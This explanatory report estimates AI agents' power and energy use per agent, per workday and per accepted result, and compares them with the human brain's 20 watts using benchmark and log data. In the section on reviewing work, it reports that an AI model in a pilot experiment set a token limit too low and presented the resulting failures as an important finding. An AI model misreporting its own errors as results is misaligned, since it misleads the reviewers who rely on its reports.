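The effect on power is large. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce running Kimi K2.6. Those 3.4 million chips are rated at about 4.4 gigawatts in total. Dividing that power by their output gives the energy per token. Multiplying the energy per token by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users accept, gives the power per session.

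| Input per request | Output of all the chips | Chip energy per token | Power per session at 35 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens/s | 0.22 J | 8 W |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens/s | 0.73 J | 26 W |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion tokens/s | 8.8 J | 307 W |

The figure in the last row is too high for most agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the chips have to process all 128,000 input tokens before generating any output. But an agent's next request is nearly always the previous one plus a few additions, and a well-run system keeps the old part in the KV cache, so the chips only have to process the additions.

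But keeping it there takes memory. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed sessions that staff at the research firm SemiAnalysis had run with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In their runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights, the median request had 88,000 tokens of context and one in ten had more than 272,000. Eight B300 chips, the same kind as in a GB300 rack, had room for about 43 million tokens of context, which was barely enough for 384 agents. Eight B200 chips had room for only 22 million. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the weights take up the same space on both, so the B300 has about twice as much left for context.

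### Counting agents per megawatt

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, launched a benchmark that measures agents directly. The company's *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports the maximum number of coding agents per megawatt of accelerator power that a system can serve at an acceptable speed.

The agents replay recorded sessions of real coding work. To make the recordings, Artificial Analysis had three open-weight models fix issues in public code repositories, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. A session can last up to 200 turns. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* shows that the input to each turn ranges from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and averages 27,000, while the median output is about 150 tokens. Hardware makers get 500 sample sessions for tuning their systems, but they don't see the ones used in the test.

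During the test, each simulated agent sends a recorded request, waits for the answer, pauses to simulate a tool call and then sends the next request. The pause lengths come from a record of real tool calls and range from under a tenth of a second to 5 seconds, with a median of about 1 second. For the launch results, Artificial Analysis kept doubling the number of agents until the system missed its speed target, then searched between the last two numbers for the exact limit. Three-quarters of requests had to receive tokens at the target speed or faster. At the slowest target, 95% also had to receive their first token within 10 seconds.

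Nvidia published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second. A GB300 rack served 61,400 agents per megawatt and a system built from H200s, the last version of the H100 generation, served 2,600:

1,000,000 W / 61,400 = 16 W per agent on the GB300

1,000,000 W / 2,600 = 385 W per agent on the H200

Launch coverage gave a different number for the same rack. Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, reports 91,507 agents per megawatt, or 11 watts each, at a target of 20 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis lists its targets as 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, while Nvidia's technical post lists 30, 100 and 300. Multiplying agents by target speed gives nearly the same total for both results, 1.84 million and 1.83 million tokens a second per megawatt.

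| System | Target | Agents per megawatt | Chip power per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 20 tokens/s | 91,507 | 11 W |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 30 tokens/s | 61,400 | 16 W |
| AMD MI355X, 8 chips | 20 tokens/s | 3,551 | 282 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 30 tokens/s | 2,600 | 385 W |

The comparison between systems is less fair than it looks in the table. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 setup, and Artificial Analysis verified it. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and AMD systems itself, so it cautions that they may have more room for improvement. Serving software for DeepSeek V4 Pro was also changing almost daily at the time. The 16-watt figure is therefore good evidence of what a well-tuned GB300 can do, but the 385-watt figure is weaker evidence for the H200, because a specialist could probably have got better performance from it.

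### Why the older chip did so badly

Tuning alone is unlikely to explain a 24-fold gap. Chung and colleagues compared the H100 and B200 at equal response speeds and found that the B200 used a median of 35% less energy per token, though it didn't use less in 9 of the 72 comparisons. Those tests mostly used smaller models, which leave plenty of memory for sessions on either chip.

Even at 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro would fill 800 of the 1,128 gigabytes on eight H200s, leaving 328 gigabytes for the contexts of all the agents. Nvidia's figure of 1.4 agents per H200 implies that the eight chips served only about 11 agents, so each reading of the weights produced very little output. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, of which the weights would take 4%, and it served 57.5 agents per chip.

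This is why adding chips can reduce the energy each agent uses. In one of Chung and colleagues' tests of GPT-OSS 120B, one chip had room for 64 sessions, while two had room for 2,048 and used less energy per token. The advantage of a large rack also grows with the size of the model. Nvidia reports that on SemiAnalysis's recorded sessions, the GB300 produced up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about 80 times as many with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

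### Newer results with a larger model

Artificial Analysis no longer reports agents per megawatt. Its charts now plot total tokens per megawatt against the speed each agent receives, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the headline model. The total includes input tokens, even cached ones, so converting it to a number of agents requires knowing how long the inputs were.

A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints from the industry consortium MLCommons, does report the number of sessions. It replays coding and office work in which the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the three-hundredth. In the November results for Kimi K3, described by Nvidia (2026), 48 GB300 chips served 48 sessions at 56 tokens a second on 60 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per session. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system served sessions at 50 tokens a second for about 99 watts each, a provisional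 result that MLCommons has not yet verified.

The same kind of chip needed 16 watts per agent in one test and 1,250 in the other. Kimi K3 has less than twice as many weights as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which can't explain a 77-fold difference. The MLPerf test also used longer contexts and a higher speed, and its speed measure includes the wait for the first token, which Artificial Analysis limits separately. The chips therefore had to respond much faster, and each ran only one session, so they got little benefit from batching.

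The power figures also differ in what they cover. Artificial Analysis measures only the power used by the chip and its attached memory. Nvidia describes its MLPerf comparison as per kilowatt of provisioned power, which should cover more. But 1,250 watts per chip is less than the GB300's rating of 1,400, so it can't include all the power a site would have to provision.

Sixteen watts is still the best available figure for an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro at a moderate speed. The MLPerf result suggests that this figure doesn't apply to a larger model that has to answer quickly.

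### From the chip to the building

Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 2.5 times rated chip power in a data center filled with GB200 racks. Artificial Analysis's 16 watts is measured power, so multiplying it by 2.5 gives a different answer than multiplying rated power by 2.5.

Each chip's power draw can be calculated from Nvidia's two sets of results. At 57.5 agents per chip, 61,400 agents need 1,068 chips. Those chips shared a megawatt, so each drew about 940 watts, or two-thirds of its 1,400-watt rating. The same calculation gives roughly 540 watts for the H200, which is rated at 700. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The xPU-athalon* that Nvidia's A100 and H100 draw only 45% to 60% of their rating while they write tokens, because the arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Agents also process new input, which keeps those units busier.

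| Starting point | Chip power per agent | Multiplier | Facility power per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured draw, accelerators at 50–70% of the total | 16 W | 1.4–2 | 23–33 W |
| Measured draw, Epoch AI's factor | 16 W | 2.5 | 41 W |
| Rated power, Epoch AI's factor | 24 W | 2.5 | 61 W |

The first row uses Chung and colleagues' figure for accelerators' share of data-center power. The last row is the right one for estimating how many agents a site could hold, but it overstates the electricity an agent uses. The 41-watt figure holds only if power use in the rest of the building falls in proportion to the chips' power use. If the other equipment drew its full allowance of 2,100 watts per chip while the chip drew 940, the agent's share would be 53 watts.

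An agent that draws 41 to 61 watts has an energy ratio of about 2 to 3, calculated by dividing its power by the brain's 20 watts. The H200 agent draws 960 watts based on measured draw, or 1,250 watts based on rated power, so its ratio is roughly 50 to 60.

### Slowing the agent to human speed

Thirty tokens a second is much faster than ordinary speech, which runs at about 150 words a minute, or a little over 3 tokens a second. If agents only had to match the speed of speech, more of them could share each chip.

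Power per agent should fall roughly in proportion to speed. The GB300 results support this between 30 and 20 tokens a second, since the rack used about 0.54 joules per token at one target and 0.55 at the other. At those speeds the rack had apparently gained nearly everything it could from batching, so slowing each agent only spread the same output across more sessions. Running agents part of the time has the same benefit, since an agent that runs at 30 tokens a second for a third of the time produces as much as one that runs steadily at 10, and uses about the same energy.

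| Pace | Tokens per second | Facility power per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark target | 30 | 41–61 W |
| Tom Davidson's figure for one human worker | 10 | 14–20 W |
| Speed of thought, as Epoch AI estimated it | 8.3 | 11–17 W |
| Ordinary speech | 3.3 | 4–7 W |

At any of the three human paces, a GB300 agent draws no more than about a brain's 20 watts, even including its share of the whole building's power. The lower rows are extrapolations. A waiting session still occupies memory, so at some point the rack would run out of memory for contexts before it ran out of computing power. Operators can move idle contexts to cheaper memory, but bringing them back takes time and some energy.

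The benchmark's speed is also approximate, because most requests ran faster than the target and agents generated no tokens while they waited for tools. In the MLPerf run, 48 sessions at 56 tokens a second each would have produced about 2,700 tokens a second without pauses, but they produced 2,210. This suggests that agents spend roughly a fifth of their time between requests.

Vladimir Nesov made an early version of this argument in an online discussion in 2024. Another participant had compared the brain's 20 watts with the 700 watts of each H100 and concluded that AI was many orders of magnitude less efficient. Nesov replied that a model at the level of GPT-4 would need only about 1 to 2 watts. He divided the total power of the GPUs needed to run the model by the number of copies running on them at once, then calculated what each copy would draw if slowed to human speed. For a model with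 30 trillion parameters (weights), he estimated 30 to 60 watts at most. He also argued for including the power used by the rest of the data center, which would raise the figure for each H100 from 700 watts to between 1,200 and 1,400.

Nesov's method was right, and the GB300 result is close to his number. A GB300 agent that draws 16 watts at 30 tokens a second would draw 1.8 watts at the pace of speech. But he was writing about the H100 generation, and an H200 agent slowed to the same pace would still draw about 43 watts. Nesov assumed a full batch. An H200 system can fill one with short chats on a moderately sized model, which was how most people used AI in 2024, but not with DeepSeek V4 Pro and contexts of 27,000 tokens.

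### What these watts leave out

Companies rarely disclose the size of their closed models. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6, so Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. Epoch AI also guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells at cost, in which case GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. Its power per agent could be higher by a similar factor, although prices reflect much besides electricity. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, which they believe have a similar number of weights. If they are right, an agent running one of the leading closed models probably draws well over 16 watts on a GB300.

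Real data centers also have unused capacity. Artificial Analysis keeps every simulated agent active for the whole test and loads each system to its limit. Customer demand varies during the day, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours and encouraged off-peak use. If a rack runs half full and its power stays the same, the power per agent rises from 41 watts to 81. In practice the increase would be smaller, because chips draw less power under lighter loads.

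An agent's tools also use power. Searching a database or testing a program takes an ordinary processor, and AA-AgentPerf replaces that work with a pause. Coutand (2026), in *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*, writes that data centers have to fit these processors within the same limited power supply. Nvidia, her employer, advertises a processor as supporting 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest conventional one, which suggests that the load is big enough to matter to buyers. In the agent systems profiled in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, the rest of the machine used about 70% as much energy as the accelerator on mathematics problems. At that rate, the rest of the machine would add about 11 watts to the GB300 agent's 16. Epoch AI's multiplier would cover this only if the tools ran on the same servers as the model.

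The largest omission from AA-AgentPerf is how much work the agents complete. The benchmark replays sessions recorded earlier with other models, and it sends the next request whether or not the last answer would have fixed the bug. Artificial Analysis checks that tuning hasn't made the model less accurate, but it counts open sessions, including any that would have ended in failure. An agent drawing 50 watts might do a few minutes of a programmer's work in an hour, or several days' worth, and distinguishing these cases requires measuring the energy used per finished task.

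## How much energy does an AI use to do a day of human work?

At 20 watts, a brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour day. Three reasonable ways of estimating an AI's energy use for the same work give about 0.3, 6 and 20 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 2, 38 and 125 times as much as the brain. Each method combines a few measurements with several guesses, and the guesses account for much of the spread.

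### Energy per word

The simplest way to compare output is to count words. Olin-Ammentorp takes 200 words a minute as a typical pace of conversation. A brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, so each spoken word uses 6 joules. The figure is 4 joules at 300 words a minute and 12 joules at 100. For language models, Olin-Ammentorp counts two tokens per word, which is high for English and so overstates the energy they use per word.

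| Who or what produces the words | Accelerator or brain energy per word |
|---|---|
| Person talking | 6 J |
| Qwen 3 32B chatting, 512 sessions on a B200 | 0.3 J |
| Qwen 3 32B reasoning, 128 sessions on a B200 | 0.6 J |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro agent on a GB300 | 1.1 J |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro agent on an H200 | 26 J |
| Models serving one request at a time on eight H100s | 20 to 66 J |

On the B200 and GB300, where many sessions share each chip, the models use much less energy per word than a person does. The GB300 agent uses under 3 joules per word, even including the energy used by the rest of the building. The H200 agent uses more than four times as much as a person because few agents fit on each chip. The last row comes from *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, which reran seven model configurations without batching. The output rate fell to an eleventh while power fell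 by only a third, so each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average.

However, words are a poor measure of work. Someone who spends an eight-hour day on a 1,000-word report uses 576 joules of brain energy per word, 96 times the figure for speech. Most of that energy goes into reading, thinking and discarding drafts. AI agents also process far more text than they write. In the coding sessions that The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* analyzes, the model's output made up only about 0.4% of the tokens it processed. Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that his comparison assumes language is a necessary basis for thought.

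### Three estimates of a workday

The quickest way to estimate a workday's energy is to multiply an agent's power by eight hours. A well-tuned GB300 agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro draws about 41 watts, including its share of the building:

41 W × 8 h ≈ 0.33 kWh

That is about twice what the brain uses.

Another method starts from the cost of finished tasks. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed used a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which people and models did the same software tasks. For work that took people 13 hours, the models cost about $80 at API prices, which are what developers pay to send requests to a model. That is about $6 per hour of human work, which the blogger estimates would rent an H100 for half an hour. An eight-hour workday would then take four H100-hours.

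The post doesn't convert this into energy. An H100 has a 700-watt rating, and adding the rest of the data center raises that to between 1,200 watts, the low end of Nesov's range, and 1,750 watts, using Epoch AI's factor of 2.5. At 1,500 watts:

4 h × 1,500 W = 6 kWh

That gives an energy ratio of about 38.

A model posted on the EA Forum in 2026 works backward from what customers pay for tokens. Its author assumes that a workday-equivalent takes about 12 million tokens at an average of $1.40 per million, that 60% of the price goes on delivering the tokens, and that electricity makes up 12% of the delivery cost:

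12 million tokens × $1.40 per million = $16.80

$16.80 × 60% × 12% = $1.21 of electricity

$1.21 / $0.06 per kWh ≈ 20 kWh

| Method | Starting point | Energy per workday | Energy ratio | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent power | 41 W for 8 hours | 0.33 kWh | 2 | Time running |
| Accelerator time | 4 H100-hours | 6 kWh | 38 | Work done |
| Token prices | $16.80 of tokens | 20 kWh | 125 | Work done |

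### Which inputs are measurements?

The agent-power estimate is based on the best measurement, because Artificial Analysis counted how many agents a real system could serve per megawatt. The multiplier for the rest of the building is less certain. Google reports that its total serving energy, including idle capacity, is about 1.7 times the energy its active accelerators use. With that multiplier, the 16-watt GB300 agent would draw 27 watts instead of 41, and a workday would take 0.22 kilowatt-hours. A much bigger assumption is that an agent does an hour of human work in each hour it runs, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

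For the accelerator-time estimate, METR measured how long people took and what the models' runs cost. The half-hour of H100 time was not measured but calculated, by dividing a $6 API price by a rental price of about $12 an hour on Amazon's cloud. At $3 an hour, the same $6 would buy two hours, and the workday would take 24 kilowatt-hours. If half the API price were profit, the energy estimate would halve. The estimate also covers only tasks that models could already complete.

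Every input to the EA Forum model is a guess, expressed as a range of probabilities. The token count matters most, and it has changed a lot since the original version, which assumed about 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million. A reader then pointed the author to SemiAnalysis's records of real work by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, such as building financial models, analyzing company earnings and turning spreadsheets into dashboards.

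In those records, eight hours of analyst work seemed to cost between $7 and $30. The average price was only about $1 per million tokens because most tokens came from the cache, and Anthropic charges much less for those. That implies 7 to 30 million tokens per workday, so the author cut the assumptions to around 10 million tokens and $1 per million. The averages of the new ranges are slightly higher, at 12 million and $1.40. With the old values for these two inputs and the current values for the rest, a workday would take 840 kilowatt-hours, more than 5,000 times the energy the brain uses.

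The new token count is more credible because it comes from work that somebody wanted done. It also roughly matches a figure caseymilkweed quotes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where agents used about 29 million input tokens and half a million output tokens per eight-hour run. Each run cost $123, or more than $4 per million tokens, partly because of poor caching. The EA Forum author still allows for tens of millions of tokens per workday, since analyst work may be easier to automate than jobs that need more judgment.

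### What coding agents' logs add

Claude Code records its token use, so users can get an exact token count for this calculation. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) examined logs from his own software work. His median session made 24 requests, processed 592,000 tokens and used an estimated 41 watt-hours. On a typical day, he ran two or three sessions at once for a few hours, which used about 1,300 watt-hours and cost $15 to $20.

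The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who wrote the Climate Brink article, used agents more heavily. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts, which generated more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this took 170 kilowatt-hours, or 3 a day, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9. His estimate for his busiest day, when several agents worked through a large geographic analysis, was 11 kilowatt-hours.

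Couch's typical day of agent use took 8 times the energy a brain uses in a workday, and Hausfather's took 19 times. These ratios don't measure how much energy an AI needs to do a day of human work, because the logs don't record how much human work the agents did. Both men were also working while their agents ran.

The energy figures are much less certain than the token counts, and Couch calls his method for estimating them "napkin math". He deliberately started from Epoch AI's most energy-intensive case, a GPT-4o query with 100,000 tokens of input, which Epoch AI estimated used 40 watt-hours. He then assumed that energy is proportional to price. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for a new input token, and a cached input token costs a tenth as much as a new one. This gave him 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, 390 per million new input tokens and 39 per million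 cached tokens.

Hausfather applied three published methods, including Couch's, to his own token counts and got totals between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours. The result depends heavily on how much energy a cached token takes, because 96% of his tokens came from the agent rereading its context at each step. The Climate Brink assumes a cached token takes 10% as much energy as a new input token, with bounds of 1% and 25%. The logs repeat each response's token count on several lines, so adding up every line would have more than doubled the token total.

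| Estimate | Energy per million tokens | Energy per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| EA Forum model | 1,680 Wh | 1,200 Wh |
| caseymilkweed, at 1,500 W per H100 | — | 120 Wh |
| Couch | 69 Wh | 75 Wh |
| The Climate Brink | 53 Wh | — |

The EA Forum model's figure for energy per token is about 30 times Hausfather's. The two workloads aren't identical, but both consist mostly of cached tokens, so the mix of tokens can't explain such a large difference.

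### Why the estimates disagree

The accelerator-time estimate assumes $49 of API use per workday, about three times what the EA Forum model assumes, but gives less than a third of the energy. The two estimates differ tenfold in the electricity used per dollar of AI use.

Estimates of energy per dollar can be checked against a company's revenue and power capacity. Couch multiplied his 75 watt-hours per dollar by Anthropic's revenue, then about $10 billion a year, and got an average of 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You of Epoch AI had put the company's total capacity at over 1 gigawatt and inference at more than 8% of it, so Couch's figure looks plausible, though perhaps low. At the EA Forum model's 1,200 watt-hours per dollar, inference alone would have needed almost 1.4 gigawatts. That would have left nothing for training unless Anthropic had far more than 1 gigawatt.

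Some of the excess comes from an inconsistency in electricity prices. One basis for the model's 12% electricity share is a 1-gigawatt data center that costs $35 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power. Running at full load all year, it would use 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which works out to about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The model then converts dollars into energy at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using 15 cents in both steps reduces the workday from 20 kilowatt-hours to about 8, and the energy ratio from 125 to about 50.

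Prices are a weak guide to energy use because most of the money pays for other things. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* compared four hardware platforms at the same rate of output. The accelerators cost $24,000 to $34,000 secondhand and used $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year, even at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. Because electricity is such a small part of the cost, an error of a few percentage points in its assumed share changes the energy estimate a lot. The EA Forum author puts the share anywhere from 5% to 20%, which changes the estimate fourfold.

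Hardware and model size account for much of the remaining difference. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 chips, at 960 watts of facility power, would use 7.7 kilowatt-hours in eight hours. That is close to the accelerator-time estimate of 6 kilowatt-hours, which also assumes H100-generation chips. In the MLPerf test, each GB300 chip ran one fast session of the larger Kimi K3. Eight hours of such a session would use 10 kilowatt-hours, not counting most of the building's power use. The agent-power method can therefore give from 0.33 to 10 kilowatt-hours, depending on the system.

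The agent-power estimate also differs from the others in counting hours of running time rather than finished work. Artificial Analysis's recorded sessions allow a rough conversion. Each turn averages 27,000 input tokens, so 12 million tokens would cover about 440 turns. The median output of 150 tokens takes 5 seconds to write at 30 tokens a second, followed by a pause of about a second for a tool. All 440 turns would take around 45 minutes and, at 41 watts, use 30 watt-hours, a fifth of what the brain uses in a working day.

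This estimate is probably too low, because a few long outputs can add a lot of time and the calculation leaves out the wait for each first token. If these tripled the running time, the agent would use about 90 watt-hours, still less than the brain uses. At the speed *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* measured, an agent would take 55 minutes to do an eight-hour job, close to the 45 minutes calculated here. But the calculation assumes that DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed at the work and could do it with as few tokens as Opus 4.7.

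For the leading closed models, the most defensible estimate multiplies the spending in SemiAnalysis's records, $7 to $30 per workday, by Couch's figure of 75 watt-hours per dollar. By this estimate, an analyst's day of work takes 0.5 to 2.3 kilowatt-hours, or 3 to 14 times what the brain uses. The spending comes from real work, and the energy per dollar is at least consistent with how much power Anthropic had. The range applies only to work the models can already do, and it could be several times too low or too high.

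### Energy per correct answer

Exam answers are either right or wrong, so the energy used per correct answer can be measured without converting tokens into work. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* measured the energy accelerators used while 86 models answered questions in large batches. Among configurations scoring at least 80% on AIME, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a workstation chip used the least energy per correct answer, 1.5 watt-hours, and GLM-4.7 on eight H100s used the most, 50 watt-hours. Both the model and the hardware contribute to the gap.

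The AIME gives students three hours for 15 problems, during which a brain uses 60 watt-hours. A student who solves all 15 uses 4 watt-hours per correct answer, and one who solves five uses 12. Per correct answer, the models use 0.4 to 12.5 times as much energy as the first student and 0.1 to 4 times as much as the second. Applying Google's factor of 1.7 for the rest of the data center would raise these ratios, but the most efficient model would still use less energy per correct answer than either student.

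The median configuration used 5.9 watt-hours per correct answer on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, but only 0.12 on a test of following simple instructions. Energy use also depended heavily on the model. IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning turned on used 27 times as much energy as one of Google's Gemma 4 models with reasoning turned off, and scored two points lower.

Harder work takes more energy, and reasoning is one of the main causes. Chung and colleagues found that problem solving used an average of 4,625 joules per response, about 25 times the 184 joules used by ordinary chat. The problem-solving responses had about ten times as many tokens, and each token took about two and a half times as much energy.

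That comparison involves different tasks, so the October 2026 measurements of open-weight models isolate the effect of reasoning better: 44 of the configurations answered the same questions with reasoning on and off. Turning it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average, and the median change in score was a gain of 4.5 points. Eight of the 44 scored lower with reasoning, partly because more of their answers were cut off by the length limit.

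Raising that limit recovered many of the lost points, but the energy this took varied widely between models. In the last doubling of the limit, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used 1 extra watt-hour for each point it gained on the 2026 AIME, while GLM-5.3-Flash used 239. Each token late in a long answer took two to five times as much energy as an early one. The last few points of accuracy can therefore take an AI worker more energy than all the earlier ones.

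At the other extreme, some configurations used as much as 815 watt-hours per correct answer because they almost never got one right.

### Counting failed attempts

The successful results also have to account for the energy of the failed attempts:

energy per accepted result = energy per attempt / success rate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's coding agents perform in its own research and where their performance remains uneven. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

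Results also depended on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code. Agents have succeeded less often in freelance work. In tests described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI output with a paid professional's on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Anthropic's Fable 5, since replaced by newer versions, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test launched.

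The table applies these rates to the agent-power estimate of 0.33 kilowatt-hours. The calculation assumes that every attempt uses the same energy and that the agent runs for as long as a person would take.

| Work | Success rate | Energy per accepted workday | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds | 100% | 0.33 kWh | 2 |
| Checking training runs | 79% | 0.42 kWh | 2.6 |
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours | 46% | 0.71 kWh | 4.5 |
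| Research tasks of 4–8 hours | 35% | 0.94 kWh | 5.9 |
| Complex inference code | 25% | 1.3 kWh | 8.2 |
| Freelance projects | 15.8% | 2.1 kWh | 13 |

The success rates come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the energy figure from DeepSeek's, so the table shows how much failure affects the energy ratio, not how much energy any one system uses. Failure can multiply it by six even when the hardware and model are efficient.

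Caseymilkweed's estimate covers tasks that models complete reliably, so it needs little correction for failed attempts unless someone extends it to harder work. In the EA Forum estimate, a workday-equivalent is a task that succeeds about half the time. Counting only accepted results would double that estimate to about 40 kilowatt-hours, unless the spending records behind it already include failed attempts.

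An agent that fails a task once often fails again for the same reason, so dividing by the success rate doesn't imply that retrying will finish every task. A person may have to do many of the remaining 54%. A higher success rate can also come from choosing easier tasks. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better delegation could explain some of the improvement.

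### The cost of checking the work

Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. If a person spends half an hour reviewing each attempt at a three-hour task, and 46% of attempts succeed, each accepted result takes about 2.2 attempts and 65 minutes of review. The reviewer's brain uses only 22 watt-hours, compared with the agent's 267, but the review reduces the human time saved from three hours to less than two. Per workday of human time saved, the agent uses 1.1 kilowatt-hours, and its energy ratio rises from 4.5 to 7.

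Agents may also need help before their work is reviewed. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the six months before September 2026, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting those successes as fully automated work overstates how many workers the agents replaced.

In October, Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this still counts as failure by an employer's standard, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it.

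Dividing the energy by 65% would be a mistake, because that figure measures how much of each result was good enough, not how many results were. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who missed the error would have accepted a false result, while one who caught it would have had to rerun part of the experiment, using more energy and human time.

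In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round with six models, including those two newer ones. Again, none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, so that job has no meaningful energy ratio yet.

AI can already do some parts of a researcher's job acceptably. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. It is therefore possible to calculate an energy ratio for chart-making, though not for a whole researcher.

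### What does $2,400 of AI a day amount to?

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, valued at the list prices outside developers pay. At the EA Forum model's 1,200 watt-hours per dollar, that much AI would use 2,880 kilowatt-hours, as much as 18,000 brains use in a working day. At Couch's 75 watt-hours per dollar, it would use about 180 kilowatt-hours, as much as roughly 1,100 brains.

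OpenAI's figures for running time suggest that the higher estimate is wrong. The average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, or about 46 hours. Over that time, the higher estimate of 2,880 kilowatt-hours works out to 63 kilowatts per running agent, enough to power 18 GB300 chips and their share of the building's overhead. Couch's figure works out to about 4 kilowatts, enough for slightly more than one chip and its overhead, which is high but possible for a large, fast model.

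At 41 watts per agent, the same 46 hours would take less than 2 kilowatt-hours. Estimates of one researcher's daily AI energy therefore range from about 2 to 2,880 kilowatt-hours. The comparison is rough, because the $2,400 is a median and the running time is an average. According to Udinmwen, some researchers use up to $23,000 a day. Under the EA Forum model, that would draw more than a megawatt around the clock for one person.

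It is even harder to say how many workers $2,400 a day represents.

| Basis for the conversion | Workers per researcher |
|---|---|
| Analyst work at $7 to $30 a day | 80 to 340 |
| METR's software tasks at $49 a day | 49 |
| Agents' running time | 5.7 |
| OpenAI staff's stated trade-off | 0.7 |

The last row comes from a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If that is the break-even point, six people with agents are as useful as ten without, so each person's agents add the equivalent of two-thirds of a colleague. The answers are guesses, but they are about useful research, which spending and running time don't measure.

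The gap between 0.7 and 340 makes sense if researchers use agents for work they would never have hired anyone to do. When an agent is cheap compared with a salary, it can be worth trying ten versions of an experiment and keeping one, or having an agent check something that probably isn't broken. This adds to the bill and the electricity use but replaces little human work. OpenAI's researchers also complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' judgment, so some of the $2,400 paid for output that nobody wanted.

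## What changes when bodies, upbringing, training and manufacture are counted?

A worker's body uses about five times as much energy as the brain alone, and feeding, housing and raising that worker takes far more. An AI worker also depends on training runs, failed experiments and chip factories. Depending on which of these are counted, the same AI can use 27 times as much energy as a person or less than a fiftieth as much.

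Running the AI takes about 1 kilowatt-hour per workday-equivalent, within the range of 0.5 to 2.3 for an analyst's work. Measurements by Zeinali and colleagues support a figure of about that size. GLM 5.2 used 0.43 megajoules (119 watt-hours) per professional task and saved an expert 1.64 hours on average, counting failed runs in both figures. That comes to 0.58 kilowatt-hours for every eight hours saved, excluding cooling. The time saved is less certain than the energy, because an AI judged the work, and it agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons.

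### The worker's side

At Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 100 watts, a whole body uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours in eight hours of work and 2.4 kilowatt-hours over the full 24 hours. It also uses energy on weekends and holidays, so someone who works 230 days a year needs 876 kilowatt-hours of food energy annually, or 3.8 per working day.

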